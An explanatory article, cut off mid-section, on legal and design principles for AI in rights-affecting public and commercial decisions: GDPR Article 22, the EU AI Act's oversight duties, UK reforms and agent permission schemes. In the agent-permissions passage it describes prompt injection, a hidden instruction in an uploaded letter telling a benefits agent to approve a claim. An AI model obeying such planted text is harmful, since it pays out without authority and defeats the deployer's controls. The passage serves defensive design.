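# Bounded authority, human oversight and reversibility as design principles for AI in rights-affecting decisions

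## What is a rights-affecting decision, and what do the six principles ask for?

Bounded authority, human oversight and reversibility are design principles for AI systems that help public bodies and companies decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job, a visa or medical cover, and whom an inspector or the police will investigate. Lawyers, regulators and researchers also propose transparency, democratic governance and redress. All six principles respond to the worry that an organisation using such a system can decide far more cases in an hour than its staff could, that one mistake recurs in every similar case, and that the people affected may never learn that software was involved.

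A system usually involves two organisations. The provider builds or supplies it, and the deployer is the agency or company that uses it to make decisions about people. The person affected, whom the decision is about, often has no contract with the provider and never sees what the system shows the deployer.

The usual legal starting point for defining a rights-affecting decision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions that a machine takes alone, where the decision has "legal effects concerning him or her" or "similarly significantly affects him or her". A rights-affecting decision is one with either of those effects, whether a person or a machine takes it, because being refused a housing benefit is just as serious when an official makes the decision.

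A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an authority denies child benefit or citizenship, a border officer refuses entry, or a company cancels a contract. The second phrase covers decisions that do comparable harm without changing a person's legal position, such as a lender's refusal of credit or an employer's rejection of a job application. Its scope is unclear. An advertisement for clothes does not normally qualify, but repeatedly advertising high-interest loans to someone the advertiser knows is in financial trouble might.

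### Deciding, recommending, selecting

A system can take part in such a decision in several ways, and a single field often uses all of them. The table lists typical forms.

| Field | The system decides alone | The system recommends | The system selects whom to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Stops a payment when reported income passes a limit | Scores a claim for an official | Picks claims for a fraud check |
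| Credit | Refuses an online application | Gives a loan officer a risk score | Flags an account for investigation |
| Work | Rejects applicants below a set score | Ranks candidates for a manager | Flags workers for disciplinary action |
| Migration | Grants a travel permit when no database check finds a match | Proposes a risk rating for a visa officer | Picks travellers for questioning |
| Health insurance | Turns down a request for cover | Suggests how many days of care to fund | Picks claims for audit |
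| Policing | Issues a fine from a speed camera | Rates a detainee's risk of reoffending | Matches a face in a crowd to a watchlist |

Decision support, the middle column, means using a system to score, rank or recommend while a person formally decides. If staff routinely apply the output and have no real influence on the result, the decision is solely automated, meaning it has no meaningful human involvement, whatever the paperwork shows. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from the Texas nonprofit DG Humana, describes an invented but recognisable case in which a housing clerk may change any placement on a ranked list of applicants but has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each.

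Selecting claimants for investigation can put many innocent people under scrutiny, even though an investigator still has to find evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claimants have misstated their income, and that a model flags 90% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It flags 900 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so about 85% of those under investigation did nothing wrong. If the agency also suspends payments during the investigation, the flag itself becomes a rights-affecting decision.

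### Rules, scores and agents

Fixed-rule software applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as stopping a payment when monthly income exceeds a limit. Anyone who can read the rule can check the output against it, but the rule may still be unlawful or unreasonable. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, spread a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year and raised debts based on the result, even against people whose earnings had varied.

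Developers produce a statistical score by fitting a model to past cases whose outcomes they know, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. The model then gives each new applicant a number, such as a 12% chance of default. Someone must choose a cut-off before the score can be used to decide an application. Refusing everyone above 10% instead of everyone above 15% means turning away more good borrowers to avoid some bad ones, which is a policy choice, though it can look like a technical setting. Because the score describes a group, it can be quite accurate about people with similar records and still be wrong about the applicant.

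Agents built on language models are the newest kind. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An agent connects such a model to tools, so that it can read a file, query a database, draft a refusal letter and, if the deployer permits, send it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, describes agents as software that can make decisions and work alone or together towards objectives set in advance. Nobody writes out the steps, and the same file may lead to different steps on different days. A fixed-rule program can do only what its rules provide for, but somebody has to build an agent's limits separately, for instance by deciding which records it may change and which letters need a person's approval before it sends them.

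The law treats these kinds differently. The EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes software that only executes rules written by people, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind. A simple benefits calculator can therefore fall outside the AI Act but still be covered by the GDPR.

### The six principles

Bounded authority is a limit, set in advance by law or by design, on which decisions and actions an AI system may take by itself. It guards against drift, where a system's role expands without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an agency might buy a tool to sort incoming claims and, two years later, be using it to refuse them.

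Human oversight means that people monitor the system and can understand, reject, change or stop what it does. The reviewer is the person who checks its output in an individual case. Designers cannot foresee every claimant's circumstances, so the reviewer is supposed to notice cases that the rules or the training data never covered. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this harder. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports that empirical research finds human overseers unreliable, because they lack competence or have harmful incentives.

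Social reversibility is the ability of people and institutions to undo a decision's effects on those affected and to withdraw the system that made it. An agency can quickly restore a payment but be unable to reverse the eviction that followed the missed rent. It can also correct one case while the same software, which the office now depends on for all its work, keeps producing errors in others. Part of the remedy is to delay the harm through a rule of suspensive effect, under which a decision does not take effect while a challenge to it is pending.

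Transparency requires the deployer to tell people that a system took part in a decision and to explain the grounds for its output. The deployer must also give regulators and researchers enough information to test the system. Without this information, a person affected cannot tell a mistaken refusal from a correct one and has little reason to complain.

Under democratic governance, elected bodies, regulators and the people subject to a system have a say in whether and how a deployer uses it. In practice, this means institutional oversight, where organisations and the public control the system as a whole, rather than a reviewer checking each case. Without such oversight, a department can end up setting policy simply by buying a product. If it uses the provider's default cut-off, thousands of people could lose a benefit because of a choice that no one answerable to them made.

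Redress means putting a wrong right through correction, restoration, compensation and a change to the system. People usually get it through contestation, in which a person affected by a decision challenges it and has it reconsidered. The principle is meant to stop an organisation from admitting an error but leaving its victim to bear the consequences. Redress overlaps with reversibility, but either can occur without the other. A court can award money for a deportation that nobody can undo, and an agency that spots its own mistake can reverse it before anyone complains.

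### Where the principles come from

Most of these ideas are older than computers. Two rules of natural justice in English law, that nobody may judge their own case and that the decision-maker must hear both sides, underlie modern rights of appeal. Administrative law also limits delegation. An official to whom a legislature has given a discretion may not simply hand it to somebody else, or apply a policy so rigidly that no individual case could change the result. Bounded authority extends that idea to machines. On timing, the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments, because someone who wins later may have had nothing to live on in the meantime. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court let the government stop disability benefits without a prior evidentiary hearing, after weighing the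 recipient's interest and the risk of error against the public cost of more procedure, a trade-off still debated in much the same terms.

These doctrines mostly bind the state, but data protection law extended some of them to companies. France's data protection act of 1978 barred public and private bodies from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing that profiled the person. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted a similar rule, which Article 22 of the GDPR later replaced.

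In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The first was human agency and oversight, and the others included transparency and accountability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) followed in May with principles under which people harmed by an AI system's output should be able to challenge it. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation in November 2021, and the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, with access to a human alternative among its five principles. None of these documents was binding. They gave later legislators terms to use, but were too brief to address most of the hard questions, such as how much time a reviewer needs or who pays for an appeal.

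Reversibility has less grounding in law. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can change a technology easily only while it is still too new for anyone to know what is wrong with it, and should therefore prefer technologies that it can correct later. Some philosophers now apply this reasoning to AI, treating its introduction as an experiment on society that must stay correctable. UNESCO's recommendation includes a related rule that a human should make the final determination where a decision's impact is irreversible or hard to reverse, but it gives nobody a right to have the effects undone.

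No law, guideline or official statement appears to list all six principles together. They draw on administrative law, data protection, engineering and democratic theory. "Social reversibility" has no settled legal meaning, though lawyers know parts of it by other names, including suspensive effect, annulment and restitution.

### Official statements in late 2026

The UN's Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote on 6 October 2026. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to the effects of AI on human rights; four earlier ones, from 2019 to 2025, dealt with new digital technologies more broadly. Thirteen states from four UN regions jointly sponsored it. In the preamble, the Council asks for transparency and explainability, "meaningful human oversight and access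 to effective remedies", and participation by many kinds of stakeholder, which covers most of the six principles in some form. The Council also reaffirms that international law applies to the design, use and governance of AI. Its resolutions do not bind states, and Shany welcomes this one but finds that it falls short in several ways.

It also asks for human rights due diligence, a systematic search for harms before and during use. The UN human rights office had covered this in a report to the Council's previous session. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office examined states' duties from a system's design through its purchase to its operation, which matters for agencies that buy systems rather than build them.

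On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which both advise the Commission, published a joint statement. The Commission's news page described this as an unusual step. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the advisers argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They would let lower-risk applications move faster and demand stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. This is the clearest recent official use of reversibility, but it only guides the pace of deployment and gives no claim to a person who has lost a benefit. DG Humana raises a related doubt about the advisers' call to protect human agency, which could mean the agency of the operator, the overseer or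 the person the system acts on.

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which reported on 14 September 2026 after ten sessions of oral evidence, was more concrete. Witnesses described systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public places without consent. The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with gaps that leave some people unable to get redress. It objected that large technology companies can too easily pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm. It called for a dedicated AI Bill.

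### The AI Act's risk classes and dates

The EU already has such a statute, though the part most relevant here does not yet apply. The AI Act sorts uses by risk. According to *AI Act*, by the Dutch law firm Law & More, it bans some practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires only transparency for certain others, and imposes no duties on minimal-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) set out two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or it can have a use listed in Annex III.

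Most rights-affecting decisions fall into the AI Act's high-risk class, the strictest for permitted systems, through Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and essential services, which include public benefits, credit scoring and health insurance pricing. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose alone, so human involvement does not remove it from the high-risk class. On that reading, a tool that ranks job applicants for a manager can be high-risk even if Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

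The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The list of high-risk uses did not change, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Modulos, a company that sells software for AI compliance, reports that public authorities must make high-risk systems already in service comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender or employer with an older system has no such deadline, and the duties apply to that system only if its design changes significantly.

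## Which decisions may an AI system be allowed to make?

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties concern how providers build a system and how deployers run it, not which decisions the system may make alone. The main EU rule on that question is still Article 22 of the GDPR, which already binds public bodies and companies.

### Article 22 and its three exceptions

Article 22 is worded as a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that data protection authorities interpreted it as a prohibition in their 2017 guidelines, and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed. If people had to invoke the right, a lender could automatically refuse thousands of applicants and stop only for the few who objected, since most would not know there was anything to object to. Under a prohibition, the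 lender needs a legal ground before it automatically refuses anyone.

A deployer may automate a decision on any of three grounds: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Saving money is not enough to make automation necessary. The 2017 guidelines give the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one popular post and has no other practical way to sift them. Consent is a weak ground when refusing means going without the job or the loan, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. Public bodies therefore rely mostly on legislation, which can allow a tax office to issue an assessment that no official has read.

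A deployer relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. These safeguards apply only after the decision, and only if the person asks. A statute that authorises automation must set its own safeguards, so these vary. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a legal basis serving a substantial public interest. The GDPR does not cover police work on crime, but a separate 2016 directive forbids the police from making adverse decisions by machine alone unless legislation authorises such decisions and provides at least for human intervention.

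### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld how it weighted the data, which it said was a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

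The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen, and the bureau that made it would not have to explain it to the applicant.

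The same reasoning could apply to companies that sell scores on tenants, job applicants or suspected fraudsters. It would not obviously apply to a company that licenses software for an agency to run itself, because the agency then produces the score.

The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. In an extreme case, Polish job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. The profile was formally a recommendation that counsellors could change, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Likely reasons included lack of time and fear of a supervisor's reaction. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

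A deployer that wants to show its staff really decide needs an independent estimate of the tool's errors as well as a count of how often staff change its recommendations, because a low rate of changes does not by itself show whether they do. Suppose officials change 1% of the recommendations. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, they may be doing exactly what they should. If an audit finds it wrong in 10%, at least 9% of people receive a wrong decision, even if every change was a correction.

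### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

Article 22 was still unamended in early December 2026, but a change is under negotiation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on data law, which is separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July. The proposal would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which a deployer may automate decisions. It would also have let a deployer treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision.

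The change to the contract exception could matter a good deal to people who work through platforms. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers lost their accounts after the company's software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute then applied the Commission's proposed wording to the same facts. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary to perform its contracts with drivers. (Uber's €825 million fine, which Rijo also links to Article 22, is a separate matter.)

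Member states have been more cautious than the Commission. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The next version restored part of it. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, changes the layout of Article 22 but again gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with the same three exceptions and minimum safeguards.

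That draft moved the more permissive reading of "necessary" into recital 38, which guides interpretation but is not binding. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, a critique of how regulators enforce the GDPR, Barczentewicz (2026) calls this reading the Commission's most useful clarification of the article and regrets its move to a recital. The move might make little difference to a dismissed driver, since a court may well follow the recital. Under the recital, a deployer should also choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated tools, but there is no comparable guidance on choosing a person instead.

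The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The proposal was still before Parliament in mid-November. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint committee draft published in Parliament in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft.

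### The United Kingdom's permission with safeguards

The UK has already gone further. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have permitted most significant automated decisions. A deployer no longer has to rely on one of three exceptions and can use almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask and let them contest the result. Stricter conditions, close to the old ones, still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

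A decision again counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. In judging this, Article 22A requires deployers to consider how far profiling produced the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. A government could therefore widen or narrow the protection without a new Act, though Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

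The EU and UK regimes can lead to very different amounts of human work. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job. In the EU, it would struggle to show that automatic rejection was necessary for so few applications, so a person should consider each of the 499 rejections. In the UK, software may reject all 499, and a person looks only at the cases of applicants who ask for a review, which is about 25 cases if 5% ask.

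The British approach saves money and gets everyone an answer sooner, and its safeguards cover every legal route, including decisions that a statute authorises. But only people who know they can request human review receive it, and they are not necessarily the people the software misjudged.

### Discretion, self-learning systems and bans

Germany sets a different limit for public authorities. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Software may calculate a fee from a fixed table, but however well it performs, it may not choose whether to order the demolition of an unlawful building where the statute provides that the authority "may" do so, because the legislature gave that choice to officials.

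The German rule has gaps. It is an ordinary statute, so a later statute can depart from it, and tax and social security have their own provisions. The social security rule allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. Section 35a also does not cover decision support, so an official may exercise discretion by adopting a score.

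France limits the kind of software that public bodies may use as the sole basis for a decision. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public bodies take individual decisions solely by algorithm, but held that these decisions may not rest solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The authority must also be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled their case.

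Under this restriction, an agency could still use machine learning if it trained a model on past cases, tested it, froze it and approved each new version, because the model would not be revising its own rules. For complex models, the duty to explain is harder to meet than this restriction.

The AI Act goes beyond limits on sole reliance on AI by prohibiting some uses outright, even when a person reviews the output. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. Other bans are partial. When predicting whether someone will commit a crime, the police may not use AI that relies solely on a profile or personality traits, but they may use AI to support an assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. They may use live facial recognition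 in public only for a few listed purposes, and even then may not base an adverse legal decision on the match alone.

A legislature can also reserve a specific decision for people. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. This protects drivers like those who sued Uber more firmly than Article 22 of the GDPR does, because the platform cannot avoid it by citing a contract or consent.

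### Systems that may grant but not refuse

Designers can also build a limit into the system. A common choice is to let the software approve requests but leave every refusal to a person, on the view that a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval.

In 2018, Canada's immigration department began using software that sorts some visitor visa applications by complexity and can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility criteria. An officer still checks for security or criminal grounds for refusal. The software does not refuse applications or recommend refusal, and any application it does not find eligible goes to an officer. More generally, the federal government's directive on automated decisions requires agencies to rate each system on a four-level impact scale, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels.

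California has applied a similar idea to private insurers. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying health care on grounds of medical necessity. The ban does not mention approvals, but the statute also reserves determinations of medical necessity to a licensed physician or other competent clinician, so it is not entirely clear whether software may approve care on its own.

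The ban on delay addresses a weakness in grant-only systems, which can disadvantage people without refusing them. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications and its officers can decide 400 a day. Without software, the work takes 25 days. If software grants 6,000 at once, officers clear the other 4,000 in 10 days, and everyone gains. Now suppose 1,000 of the original applicants fail the legal test, and the software refers all of them to officers. The share of bad applications among those officers review rises from 10% to 25%. Officers may start to treat referral as a warning sign, although 3,000 of the 4,000 people referred are entitled to a visa. If managers also cut staff because of the time saved, those 3,000 wait as long as before, while others get an answer in minutes.

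Grants can also cause harm. An agency that discovers an overpayment may demand it back years later from someone who has spent it. And when there are only 200 flats to allocate, giving one applicant a flat means refusing someone else, so decisions to grant can't be separated from decisions to refuse.

### Thresholds for sending a case to a person

A deployer can divide decisions by the model's confidence instead of by outcome. The model gives each claim a probability of being valid, and software decides only the claims above a threshold. This depends on the model being calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the claims scored at 95% are valid.

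Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims and automatically grants those that score at least 95%. The software grants 7,000 claims, of which 140 (2%) are invalid. Staff handle the other 3,000 at fifteen minutes each, which takes 750 hours. If the agency raises the threshold to 99%, the software grants 4,000 claims, 20 of them wrongly, and staff need 1,500 hours for the rest. The software would have wrongly granted 120 (4%) of the 3,000 claims that moved to staff. The extra 750 hours therefore prevent at most 120 errors, or about one for every six hours of work. If staff get more than 4% of those claims wrong, the higher threshold increases the total number of errors.

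A threshold also fails to flag doubtful cases when the model's confidence score is high. A model trained on data that contained no foreign pensions may give a confident score for a claimant who has one, and the case would then not be referred to a person. Agencies can reduce this risk by referring listed types of case whatever the score, and by having staff check a random sample of the cases with confident scores.

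### Permissions for agents

A threshold suits a system that produces one score per case, but an agent may take dozens of steps and may do harm long before any decision, for example by emailing a medical record to the wrong address. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, what it may infer, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. An agent could be allowed to read a claimant's bank statement, for example, but not to infer from pharmacy payments that the claimant is ill. The paper also separates recommendation, decision and execution, so that an agent could propose stopping a benefit without having the power to stop it.

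*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, recommends checking an agent's authority each time it tries to use a tool. A broad login issued at the start of a task shows which agent is acting, but not whether anyone authorised a particular action. In the proposed design, separate software between the agent and its tools compares each request with what a person delegated, including the permitted scope and time. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never refuse a claim", cannot replace this check because the model may not follow it.

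For a benefits office, the permissions might look like this:

| Action | Limit per action | Duration | Person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claimant's file | Only the assigned case | Until the case closes | No |
| Draft a letter | Any letter | Until the case closes | Before sending a refusal |
| Make an emergency payment | Up to €200 | 24 hours | Above €200 |
| Stop a payment | None permitted | None | A person must do it |

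A limit on each payment does not limit total spending. An agent that makes 1,000 payments of €199 stays under the cap every time but spends €199,000. The office therefore also needs a ceiling on total payments per day and per claimant. It needs a cumulative limit on access to information too, because an agent could assemble a revealing profile from records that are harmless individually. Surapani and colleagues identify cumulative limits and reliable enforcement while the agent is running as the two main unsolved problems in the field.

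They also treat prompt injection, in which text inside a document manipulates the agent, as a problem of authority. A claimant might upload a letter containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim. The letter's writer has no authority to order a payment, even though the agent can make one, so the checking software has to take account of where the instruction came from. When an agent passes work to other agents, it should give none of them more authority than it has itself. An irreversible action, such as disclosing a secret address, may need a person's approval even if it seems minor.

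### Is anyone owed a human decision?

Many of these limits rest on the assumption that a human decision is valuable in itself, or at least as a safeguard. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, challenges this in "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020). He considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and wider harm to society. He finds that none of them supports a general right. He argues that a system that gives poor reasons or discriminates needs fixing, and that officials also do both. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision, with protections for due process, privacy and equality built in.

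Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar position from American administrative law. An agency that fines a company for storing food too warm must show that its thermometer is accurate, but no court expects the inspector to explain how thermometers work. Coglianese argues that an agency can likewise justify a model by describing its purpose and design and showing that it performs as intended. Automation may even serve administrative law's traditional aim of controlling officials' discretion, which can lead to very different outcomes. A 2007 study of US asylum cases found that Colombians in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

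A reply based on dignity is that a refusal can be a serious judgement about someone's life, and that respect requires the judgement to come from a being who can understand what it means. In 2019 the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in democratic terms that those who judge should themselves be liable to judgement, as a juror may one day be a defendant, and that a machine never can be. The argument is persuasive for prison sentences and asylum. It is much weaker for parking permits, and for applicants who would rather have an automatic approval today than a later one from a person.

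Defenders of discretion point to circumstances that designers cannot foresee. For example, a claimant misses a deadline because of a hospital stay, but the form has no box for that, so a scoring model records only that the claim was late. This objection was stronger when software could use only the fields its designers had listed. A language model can find the hospital stay in the claimant's letter, but it has no mandate to weigh the illness against the deadline unless a legislature has given it one, which is the German position in section 35a. Legislatures are free to give that mandate, as Huq's side can answer, but they would then be delegating the power to make policy case by case, which is more than permission to measure something accurately.

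An agency can answer for its software just as it answers for its staff, and a law could make it pay for every wrongful refusal without proof of fault. This weakens the argument that refusals should be left to officials because someone must answer for them, and officials, unlike software, can be questioned, give evidence and face discipline. A named official who merely signs what the system produces may even make matters worse, by taking blame that belongs to those who bought the system.

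Huq's and Coglianese's arguments are strongest where everyone agrees on the right answer. If officials wrongly refuse 800 of 10,000 valid claims and software wrongly refuses 500, requiring officials to decide deprives 300 more people of money they are legally owed. It is hard to justify that loss to them on the ground that having officials decide protects their dignity.

The comparison needs a known right answer, however. Officials can check whether an income falls below a limit, but people disagree about whether a case shows "exceptional hardship", and no later event settles the matter. A model trained on past rulings can be calibrated to those rulings, but that does not show that officials decided well. Even when the outcome is factual, the evidence may be missing. A bank learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but it never learns whether most of those it rejected would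 have repaid.

The case for a human decision is therefore strongest for refusals under open-ended standards, and weak for arithmetic and most grants. Coglianese concedes that a largely automated state could lack empathy and that agencies should keep people available to listen to the public and acknowledge their difficulties. But a housing clerk with twelve seconds per name can do none of this, and a right to a human decision is worth little unless the official has the time and authority to reach a different decision from the system's.

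## What does human oversight have to include?

The AI Act sets out what officials need in order to decide differently from a high-risk system. Article 14 lists what the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to do, and Article 26(2) describes the people the deployer must assign to oversee it. Neither article yet applies to the uses listed in Annex III.

The usual labels for human involvement are less demanding. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a person as "in the loop" when they are an active part of the system's working cycle, and "on the loop" when they supervise it and intervene only if necessary. An official who can only confirm or cancel a refusal is in the loop, and so is one who can correct the income figure behind it and rerun the calculation, though the second power is far more useful to the claimant.

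### Article 14, ability by ability

Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must build suitable measures into the system, or specify measures for the deployer to implement, so that the people overseeing it have five abilities. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs every measure in full.

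Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and detect malfunctions and unexpected results. A caseworker should know, for instance, that a model's training data predates the latest change in the benefit rules. Somebody also has to watch the totals, because a caseworker who sees one claim at a time may never notice that the refusal rate has jumped from 8% to 20% overnight.

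Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a reviewer who knows about the bias can still have it.

**Reviewers must be able to interpret the system's output.** A fraud score of 80 might mean an 80% probability of fraud, or only that the claim looks riskier than 80% of other claims. If one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, then even with a perfect ranking, only 5% of the claims in the top fifth are fraudulent. A reviewer who mistakes a ranking for a probability will suspect many honest people.

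Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal matters when the output takes effect before anyone looks at it, for example when software stops a payment.

**Stopping.** Overseers must be able to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving, but a benefits system that simply stops may leave thousands of people unpaid. Its safe state might be to keep paying last month's amount while staff investigate.

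During negotiations on the Act, the European Parliament wanted an exception to this last ability for cases where human interference would increase the risk or worsen performance, but the final text has none. The idea had some basis in aviation practice. Laux points out that some aircraft manufacturers let the automated flight system override the pilot to prevent human error, while others give the pilot final authority.

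For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where it considers the rule disproportionate. It matters that the reviewers work separately. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, having a second person check the first one's decision allows for reflection, whereas two people who judge without knowing each other's answer are less open to bias from the first judgement.

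Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not specify a qualification, a number of training hours or a maximum caseload. The EDPS recommends showing trainees real examples of the system's failures, because research has found that this can reduce automation bias.

The two articles leave much for standards bodies and courts to decide. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) criticises Article 14 as a loose collection of items. The stop button is concrete, but "understanding" a system's limits is vague, and the list names automation bias but not other psychological problems such as exhaustion and poor motivation. The paper also notes that the list covers the system's output but not its input. This is a serious gap for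 benefit claims, where a system could calculate correctly but use another person's bank balance.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

The same team, drawn from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, proposes a more general test. They assume that oversight exists to reduce risk, and consider what a person needs in order to do that.

*Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A reviewer whose override has no effect on the payment software lacks this power. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. *Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through. A badly exhausted reviewer can't do this, and neither can one whose job is too dull for anyone to stay focused. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while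 giving other people's interests their due weight. A racist official with full information and a working override could use both to do harm.

On this account, a person is morally responsible for the result if, and only if, they meet the first three conditions. A caseworker who had no time to open the file is not morally responsible for missing an error in it, even if their name is on the refusal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The EDPS warns against making scapegoats of reviewers and says organisations should examine how the job is designed.

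Articles 14 and 26(2) cover the first three conditions reasonably well but barely address intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and guard against unfair rankings. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to interview people who look weaker on paper. A deployer could comply fully with Article 26(2) and still create that conflict by giving both duties to one person.

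Oversight can be more or less effective, and the test's proponents accept that the test does not determine how effective it must be for a given use. An inspector can use the four conditions to identify what a reviewer lacks, but not to decide whether 30 files a day is too many.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven started from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two requirements for the system and the people around it, both of which can be met without a reviewer checking each case.

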